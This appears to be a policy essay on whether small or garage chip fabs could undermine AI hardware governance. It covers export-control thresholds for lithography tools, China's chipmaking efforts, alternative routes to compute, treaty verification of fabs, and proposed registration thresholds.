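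The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the buyer also needs permission to give undisclosed users the weights (trained parameters) of models trained on the chips.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander cites these conditions as evidence that the government has already imposed intrusive rules on chipmakers without causing much alarm. His summary makes the conditions sound broader than they are. They apply only to exporters who want case-by-case review of a sale to China or Macau.

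The rules on manufacturing equipment are meant to stop China from making such chips itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to the controls. It also claimed authority over some tools made abroad that were produced with American technology or contain chips that were.

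The Netherlands and Japan matter because they are home to ASML and several other major toolmakers. Both introduced licence requirements in 2023, and the Dutch rules cover ASML's more advanced immersion scanners as well as its EUV machines. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) says that the allies had generally matched the American restrictions on whole countries, but not those on particular companies or uses. A Chinese fab on the American blacklist could therefore still buy certain advanced tools from allied suppliers.

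### Do the rules cover electron-beam and nanoimprint tools?

A small fab might avoid ASML's scanners by writing patterns with an electron beam or pressing them into the resist. The American rules already cover advanced versions of both. The table gives the thresholds in the main equipment entry of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List*, as it stood on 12 August 2026, and applies them to tools described earlier:

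| Type of tool | Threshold | Example | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepper or scanner | Wavelength below 193 nm, or features of 45 nm or less with overlay of 1.5 nm or less | Hacker Fab stepper: 410 nm at best | No |
| Stepper or scanner | Same | ASML's NXT:2100i: 36 nm features, 0.9 nm overlay | Yes |
| Direct-write electron beam | Beam of 15 nm or less, or overlay below 27 nm | Rice University's writer: 20 nm overlay | Yes |
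| Nanoimprint | Features of 45 nm or less | Canon's machine: 14 nm | Yes |

The feature sizes for steppers and scanners come from the rules' formula, the Rayleigh criterion with k₁ set to 0.25. The European Union (2022) used the same 45 nm threshold for imprint tools, and a copy of the European list on Eurlexa has the same 15 nm threshold for electron beams.

The overlay threshold for electron-beam tools is well placed, because tools that fall just outside it could supply very little AI computing. If overlay has to be within a third of the feature size, a tool with 27 nm overlay can make features no smaller than about 80 nm, or 135 nm by Lin's stricter ratio of a fifth. A tool good enough for a 65 nm process would therefore be covered, while one that could only manage 130 nm might not be.

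It is less clear whether the entry covers converted electron microscopes. Many have a beam narrower than 15 nm, but the entry covers equipment "designed for device processing", and their makers designed them to take pictures. A separate entry covers microscopes for imaging chips, but only those with seven features, including a stage accurate to better than 30 nm and a laser system to measure the stage's position. A second-hand microscope like Zeloof's probably doesn't have them all.

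The United States puts simpler chipmaking equipment in a category controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Those controls affect few destinations, although rules about particular buyers can still block a sale. The category doesn't include ordinary diffusion and oxidation furnaces, which are among the main tools of a garage fab. American export rules also generally exempt published information, so people in almost any country can download the plans for Hacker Fab's stepper, which draws 2 µm lines, too coarse for advanced chips. The exemption would be a serious gap if someone published plans for a machine that could make advanced chips.

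### What could a hobbyist, a company or a state do?

A hobbyist faces hardly any legal obstacles but can't make a useful AI chip. At the Z2's estimated defect density, almost none of the chip's multipliers would work. The money would also buy far more computing power if spent on finished chips. Alexander puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so the $70,000 that Carnegie Mellon's student lab cost would almost buy two.

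A well-funded company might eventually make useful chips at 65 nm or even 28 nm. But a company like Fab2 or SecureFoundry has investors, employees and a public address, and must obey the law where it operates. Such companies weaken the controls only if they sell to people the controls are meant to exclude. If Fab2 exported complete fabs, the electron-beam writers in them would need to be fairly crude to stay outside the main equipment entry. A company in a restricted country would have to smuggle its advanced tools or develop them itself.

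States have far more money. With China's backing, its largest foundry, SMIC, makes 7 nm-class chips without EUV by using older scanners and repeated patterning. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala estimated that China was about five years behind in advanced logic chips, since SMIC's process shipped in 2023 and TSMC's 7 nm process in 2018. By late 2024 SMIC had put tens of thousands of wafers through its advanced processes to make the main die of Huawei's AI accelerators.

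Patel and colleagues report a rumour that yields were poor, especially for large dies, but give no figure. They thought the fabs would lose money without subsidies, though a government can accept that. Even if only one large die in five works, 20,000 wafers with 60 dies each still produce 240,000 working chips.

SMIC is therefore evidence against the premise that only TSMC and a few others can make useful AI chips, but much weaker evidence that anyone can make them outside the supply chain, because SMIC relies on imported tools. Huawei, which has been building its own network of fabs, relies on them too. Patel and colleagues expected that network to spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, about 14 times as much as Fab2 has reportedly raised. More than half of that equipment came from American companies. They thought that if the United States blocked every tool with any American content,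 China's existing advanced fabs would be badly impaired within six months, or unable to run at all.

Some of this equipment arrived through gaps in the rules. Patel and colleagues describe two neighbouring SMIC buildings with an automated track that carries wafers between them. One made advanced chips and was on the American blacklist, but the other was free to import tools because it officially ran only older processes.

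China is now trying to replace the imports. It has begun to produce its own immersion scanners for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China makes five lithography machines a year, while ASML makes 130.

EUV is further away. The prototype in Shenzhen had produced light but no working chips when Reuters revealed it in December 2025. Asia Times describes a national effort involving thousands of engineers, with Huawei coordinating companies and research institutes. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) calls making the light the most challenging part of EUV, but a commercial machine also has to make a lot of it.

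*Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), on iXBT, reports that Landau Flint, a start-up that grew out of research at Tsinghua University, exhibited an EUV light source in Shanghai and said that mass production was three to five years away. One of its models produces just over 15 watts for more than 100 hours at a time, compared with 600 watts for ASML's current source. If throughput is proportional to power, a scanner with the 15-watt source would expose five or six wafers an hour instead of 220.

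Someone who needs only a few thousand chips could accept a slow scanner, so China's low volumes don't by themselves rule out a small fab. The lack of working chips from Shenzhen is a more relevant warning, because a small company would have to solve the same problems with less money and fewer people. China's experience is a less useful guide for older processes, because a small fab could use electron beams where China needs fast scanners.

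### Easier ways to get the computing

For someone shut out by the controls, building a fab competes with several other options. The table sets two ideal small fabs beside some of them:

| Route | Example | Computing obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Small 130 nm fab | 1,000 wafers a year at TSMC's defect rate | 38 H100 equivalents |
| Small 28 nm fab | 1,000 wafers a year at TSMC's defect rate | 2,300 H100 equivalents |
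| Smuggling | $160 million of chips | About 4,000 H100s |
| Deceiving a foundry | 1,000 wafers | About 26,000 large dies, probably each weaker than an H100 |
| Renting | $5.5 million | 760 H100s for 100 days |

The smuggling figure comes from an American investigation made public on 8 December 2025. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, a post on a data-centre company's blog, puts the value of the H100s and H200s involved at $160 million. At $40,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips. The same day, President Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. In 2024, Patel and colleagues had found that several Chinese cloud companies and marketplaces offered H100s re-exported to China.

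According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei got thousands of leading-edge wafers from TSMC by ordering through other companies, such as the chip designer Sophgo. TSMC failed to find out who the real customer was. With 60 large dies per wafer and a yield of 44%, a thousand wafers would provide about 26,000 working dies. Huawei didn't have to solve any of the problems a small fab faces, because TSMC did the manufacturing.

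Renting H100s is cheaper still for anyone who can pass as an ordinary customer. At an assumed $3 an hour each, a training run the size of GPT-3.5's would cost about $5.5 million. The $70,000 spent on Carnegie Mellon's lab would pay for enough rental time to train GPT-2 about fourteen times.

Cloud companies can check their customers' identities, but Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several. A US executive order in October 2023 required cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2026 rule requires exporters to disclose certain remote users, but only for chips exported under the new policy.

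People could also pool ordinary computers. Training one frontier model this way would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, according to an estimate Alexander reports from Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. That share amounts to several hundred million devices, and Alexander argues that not even the Chinese government could enlist so many in secret.

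Slow connections are a large part of the problem. Devices that share a model have to keep exchanging their results, and a home internet connection is far slower than the links inside a data centre. Alexander says that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips at different sites. If frontier scale means Grok 4 or GPT-6 Astra, 0.1% of it is less than GPT-3.5 needed.

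A group that made its own weak chips would face a similar problem. It could connect them with fast links in one building, which is an advantage over phones scattered around the world. But it would first have to make the chips, while the phones already exist.

### Do these gaps defeat hardware controls?

Critics see such gaps as evidence that hardware is the wrong thing to control. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so limits based on computing are likely to fail. Ansari, who is more sympathetic to hardware governance, lists abilities that export controls assume officials have but do not give them: checking who uses a chip after its sale, noticing when someone diverts it through a third country, and stopping people from renting equivalent computing or combining weaker chips.

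Defenders reply that controls can be useful even if they have loopholes. Patel and colleagues documented many of the loopholes but still concluded that the controls had slowed China's progress and left it with far fewer H100s than it wanted. They also wrote that China had enough imported and domestic chips in 2024 to build the world's largest training cluster, if it combined them. These findings suggest that the controls hindered China's work on large-scale AI but did not prevent it.

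More efficient algorithms are a harder objection to answer, because they could make a small fab that is useless today for training a model as capable as GPT-4 good enough without better transistors. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. After four years, training such a model would take about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, a tenth of what GPT-3.5 took. For training, one year's output from the ideal 130 nm fab is equivalent to about 19 H100s rather than 38, because its chips are assumed to train at a quarter of their 8-bit speed and an H100 at half of its own. Those chips could train the model in about 400 days.

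But the same model would then need only about 76 H100s for 100 days, and renting them would cost around $550,000. If each gaming card were a sixth as fast as an H100, about 450 cards could do the work, provided the links between them were fast enough. This efficiency would let the small fab make enough chips to train the model, but almost no one would need the fab, because they could rent or buy existing chips instead.

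Efficiency gains also help the companies with the most chips, which can use the same methods to train better models. Controls might therefore still limit who reaches the frontier, even if older abilities spread. But if the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, hardware controls only delay its spread, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly algorithms improve.

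Another objection is that export controls push China to build the industry they are supposed to hold back. The Bureau of Industry and Security answers that Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades before the controls. Patel and colleagues add that subsidies and pressure to buy Chinese tools would take business from Western suppliers even without controls. Both points are plausible, but the controls could still have sped up the effort, because a Chinese fab that fears losing its foreign suppliers has a good reason to try a worse domestic machine.

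This objection matters more for the supply-chain premise than garage fabs do. Ansari warns that hardware governance depends on chipmaking staying concentrated, and that the time left to rely on this is running out. Some technical safeguards that treaties might need don't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

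If Chinese companies could make immersion scanners in quantity, they could shorten that time considerably. China could use the scanners in its own fabs and also sell them to countries or companies that ASML is not allowed to supply. A small company in one of those countries could then realistically make 28 nm chips without inventing its own lithography machine, though it would still need all the other equipment and enough experience to get a good yield.

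## Could a hidden fab be found, and should small fabs be regulated?

Export controls govern who may buy AI chips and the tools to make them. Several proposed international agreements would also send inspectors into chip factories. A fab in an ordinary building is much harder to find than one of TSMC's, but it also makes far fewer chips. The risk from hidden fabs therefore depends on whether output falls faster than visibility as a fab shrinks.

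### What proposed agreements would do about chip factories

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes an example treaty. Under Article VI, an international agency would monitor chip factories and make sure every new AI chip goes to a declared data centre. Inspectors could install cameras and count the chips at each stage of production, including the faulty ones the factory throws away.

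The treaty is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. Member countries would normally be allowed to buy AI chips from each other, but equipment purchases would carry no presumption of approval. The drafters reason that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing for much longer. Without the stricter rule, a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. If monitoring proved impossible, the drafters would, as a fallback, ban the production of new AI chips, though inspectors would still have to check what the remaining fabs were making.

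The drafters think that nobody could easily copy the supply chain in secret, because most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants run. This argument is good for chips like the H100 but weaker for chips from a small fab. The drafters expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large high-bandwidth memory, but a 65 nm chip modelled on Google's first TPU would have the multipliers without that kind of memory.

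*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes fab inspections among ten ways to check compliance. National or international inspectors would visit with the host country's permission. They could tell what kinds of chips a fab can make from its lithography machines, and work out its maximum output from the number of machines or the floor area. For example, an EUV scanner that exposes 220 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time can process at most about 77,000 wafers a year if each needs 20 EUV layers. A single-beam electron writer could pattern about two H100-sized dies a year. For a multi-beam machine, inspectors would also need to know the line width, because halving it makes the machine about 32 times slower.

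Inspectors could also take sample chips partway through production to check that they contain any tracking or reporting mechanisms the agreement requires. This may be difficult even in a cooperative fab. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed methods for checking that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture, and found that no single method gives enough protection.

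Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factories are the weak point of these inspections. They would therefore combine inspections with methods that need no permission, such as satellite images, energy data, customs records, financial records and information from insiders. Customs records would reveal less about a country that makes its own chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, pays more attention to how people use chips than to how they make them. It deliberately assumes that developers will be able to split training across many small data centres and that algorithms will improve quickly. Even so, it concludes that countries could verify rules about data-centre computing within a few years, given serious effort. Countries would install special verification hardware in data centres and set up a shared data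 centre that each side can check. Satellites and intelligence would show only roughly what another country is building. The report also discusses the uneven burden of proof for negative claims, which include a claim that a country has no secret fab.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, data centres and customers who buy the chips would have to register with the government and submit to inspections. Customers would also need permission to resell the chips. Alexander is not a neutral observer, since he wrote some of the plan's text, although he explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that he is not a co-author.

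Under the AI Futures Project's plan, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that the plan would track 98.5% of chips and assumes about ten years before untrackable computing becomes feasible. Cheap and capable small fabs would be one way to reach that point. They would also weaken Alexander's argument that chip factories are easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and their owners are bigger companies.

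### What makes a fab visible?

A large fab is almost impossible to miss. It takes years to build and needs so many approvals that *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) argued for changing American regulation to get more built. Researchers at Epoch AI already map large data centres using satellite images, building permits and other local records, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The same methods should work for large fabs.

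Most of the signs fade as a fab gets smaller. In the table below, the electricity and staff figures are rough estimates, and the output of the building-sized fab assumes 1,000 wafers a year and TSMC's defect rate:

| | Large plant | Building | Room or garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools | EUV or immersion scanners from one or two suppliers | Electron-beam writers, implanters or older scanners | Projector, microscope and furnace |
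| Electricity | 100 MW or more | Around a megawatt | A few kilowatts |
| Water and chemicals | Tens of millions of litres of water a day, gases in bulk | Regular deliveries, some of them of toxic gases | Small bottles |
| Staff | Thousands | Dozens to a few hundred | One person or a student team |
| Maintenance | Suppliers' engineers always on site | Some service contracts | Do-it-yourself |
| AI computing per year | Millions of H100s | 38 H100 equivalents at 130 nm, 2,300 at 28 nm | None |

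Tool purchases are a strong sign of a large fab. ASML sells and helps maintain every EUV scanner, so it knows where the machines are. A building-sized fab might buy only a few advanced tools, and a company like Fab2 builds its own. Such a fab would still need parts, wafers and experienced engineers, but so do other businesses. These signs are almost useless for finding a room-sized fab, because a university laboratory or a jeweller's workshop may have a similar furnace and acids.

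Public records give only limited information about a fab in a building. The records on Fab2 describe its renovation in Austin but don't establish how much other space it has or what its machines can do, even though Fab2 isn't trying to hide.

As fabs get smaller, their output falls even faster than these signs do. A production unit that starts 20,000 wafers a month could make about six million working H100-sized dies a year at TSMC's defect rate. An ideal 28 nm fab in a building might draw a hundredth of the electricity but would supply less than one two-thousandth of the computing. A garage fab is nearly undetectable from outside, but the best published chip from one is an array of 100 transistors. The fab in a building is therefore the difficult case, because it could be inconspicuous and might one day make useful chips.

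Investigators who miss the fab might still find its chips by the power they use. A year's output from the ideal 28 nm fab would draw 3.8 MW, more than twice as much as the equivalent H100s. At 130 nm, the chips would draw 0.5 MW, about as much as 400 American homes. That is harder to detect, and Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

### How much would a secret fab matter?

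The published estimates of hidden computing mostly concern existing chips. A member of the MIRI team guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape the treaty's monitoring, for example because someone hid them before it took effect. He expects inspectors to locate effectively all newly made chips. Plan A assumes that a covert project would have about 500,000 H100 equivalents when the world has 200 million. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the modelling of such projects as a best guess with "substantial uncertainty".

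Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had already brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The ideal 28 nm fab would need almost 290 years to produce that much computing power. These figures suggest that hidden or stolen chips are a much bigger problem than hidden production, though they don't give the probability that inspectors would find a secret fab.

A strict treaty could make secret fabs more attractive. Anyone who wants to get around today's export controls can smuggle or rent chips, so building a fab makes little sense. If governments found nearly all existing chips and monitored the data centres, smuggling and renting would become harder.

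The MIRI treaty also sets its limits very low. Developers would have to report any training run above 10²² operations, and training GPT-3.5 took about 260 times as many. The chips an ideal 130 nm fab makes in a year could complete a run that size in about 15 days. A fab that is irrelevant to the race between leading AI companies could therefore still undermine such a treaty.

Small amounts of computing can also be useful for research. In early work cited by the treaty's drafters, about two thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. Limits on chips alone would not stop that research, even if there were no secret fabs.

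### Is a fab like an enrichment plant?

Supporters of hardware controls often compare AI chips with enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries without certified AI regulation would not be allowed to import advanced chips.

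Like uranium enrichment, advanced chipmaking needs rare equipment and skilled staff, and has civilian uses. In either case, inspectors can count what goes in and out of a declared plant, but they would first have to find an undeclared one. Intelligence agencies can sometimes do this, as they did with Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which Western governments revealed in 2009 before it began operating.

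A small enrichment plant is far more dangerous than a small fab. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so one modest plant can change a country's military position, which a handful of AI chips can't do. Enriched uranium also lasts for thousands of years and needs no electricity, while AI chips become outdated within years and have to run for weeks or months to train a model.

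Detection is harder for chips in other respects. Inspectors can use a cloth to pick up traces of uranium left by enrichment, but traces of silicon would not reveal a fab because silicon is everywhere. A nuclear test also shakes the ground, which gives inspectors a place to start, whereas a small fab produces no such signal. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection could cover up to 1,000 km², an area larger than Berlin. Searching every building in an area that size for a small fab would be hopeless.

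The computing needed for a given ability also falls as algorithms improve, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb changes little. But nuclear inspectors may also have to keep up with changing technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, simulates a race between technology that helps countries build weapons in secret and technology that detects them. It warns that detection may stop being enough unless governments also control the enabling technology. For small fabs, that would mean paying attention to chipmaking tools before many capable fabs exist.

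### What could governments do about small fabs?

The simplest option is to leave small fabs alone. The case for this is strong for hobby and student fabs, which produce no useful AI computing and teach skills that chipmakers need. Researchers can also use them to test sensors and microfluidic devices. Small professional fabs could make replacements for obsolete parts or reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

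Enforcement would also be intrusive. Alexander accepts that drug laws have led to police raids and searches, but argues that chip rules would not, because they apply to a few large companies. That argument would not extend to rules for garages, because officials would have to inspect people's homes. Officials might also learn less than they do now, because student groups publish their designs and results freely and could stop if publishing invited an inspection.

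A threshold could exempt these groups while covering a fab that might matter. It should combine feature size with throughput, because neither is enough alone. A converted electron microscope can draw very fine lines but would take years to make a few large chips. A fab with 10 µm features can process thousands of wafers without making a useful AI chip.

Suppose a government wanted to register any fab that could make the equivalent of 100 H100s a year. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows how the wafer limit would depend on the process, assuming 200 mm wafers and TSMC's defect rate:

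| Process | H100 equivalents per 1,000 wafers | Wafers for 100 H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 38 | 2,600 |
| 65 nm | 240 | 420 |
| 28 nm | 2,300 | 43 |

A Hacker Fab lab doing 50 runs a year on its largest samples would process about a sixth of one such wafer annually, and its features would be dozens of times too coarse. But if the rule started at 130 nm, it would cover many ordinary fabs that make car parts or sensors. Starting at 65 nm would avoid most of that burden and leave out little AI computing.

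The best argument for setting a threshold early is that it would impose almost no burden today. Companies could design their fabs with the rule in mind, and officials would have only a few firms to talk to. A government that waited for a crisis might write a much broader rule. But companies might design fabs that fall just below an early threshold, and better algorithms could make it too generous. Starting with a registration duty is safer than starting with a ban because it is easier to revise.

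Governments could also register the sellers of key tools, such as multi-beam writers and complete small fabs. Wasil and colleagues describe a US precedent, the Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check some defence exports before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. A seller register would miss tools that a company builds for itself, but it would cover a company that mass-produces fabs, and watching one manufacturer is much easier than finding all its customers.

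### When should the rules change?

For now, the evidence supports exempting hobby and student fabs, asking the few companies that sell advanced small-fab tools to register, and reviewing the results regularly. The tests that separate a single working chip from a competitive fab can also show when stronger rules make sense:

| Test | Result that should prompt a review |
|---|---|
| Feature size | Working transistors at 65 nm or below, not just lines in resist |
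| Overlay | About 20 nm or better over a whole die and many layers |
| Transistor count and yield | Chips with millions of transistors, at about 1 defect per cm² or fewer |
| Repeatability | The same results for months, or at a second site |
| Throughput | Hundreds of 200 mm wafers a year |
| Cost per working chip | Computing that costs no more than renting or buying existing chips |

The table omits turnaround because a fab can make one prototype in a day and still supply almost no computing. No single result in the table should trigger new rules, because electron beams already meet the test for fine lines and large old fabs already meet the one for throughput. Independent measurements showing fine features, accurate overlay and good yield on the same chip would be a reason to require registration. If the fab could also process hundreds of wafers a year, inspections would be reasonable.

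Cost matters less if a treaty has blocked cheaper sources of computing, because a determined government might pay almost any price. A review should therefore also consider changes outside the fab, such as a much lower limit on training runs, large gains in algorithmic efficiency or Chinese exports of immersion scanners.

An annual review would probably be frequent enough, because defect rates fall slowly even at a company like Intel. A garage fab with the Z2's estimated defect density would need a hundredfold improvement to reach 1 defect per cm², while making much finer features than it can today. A well-funded company could move faster and may already have better results than it has published. That is a reason to ask companies for confidential yield and throughput figures instead of relying on their announcements.
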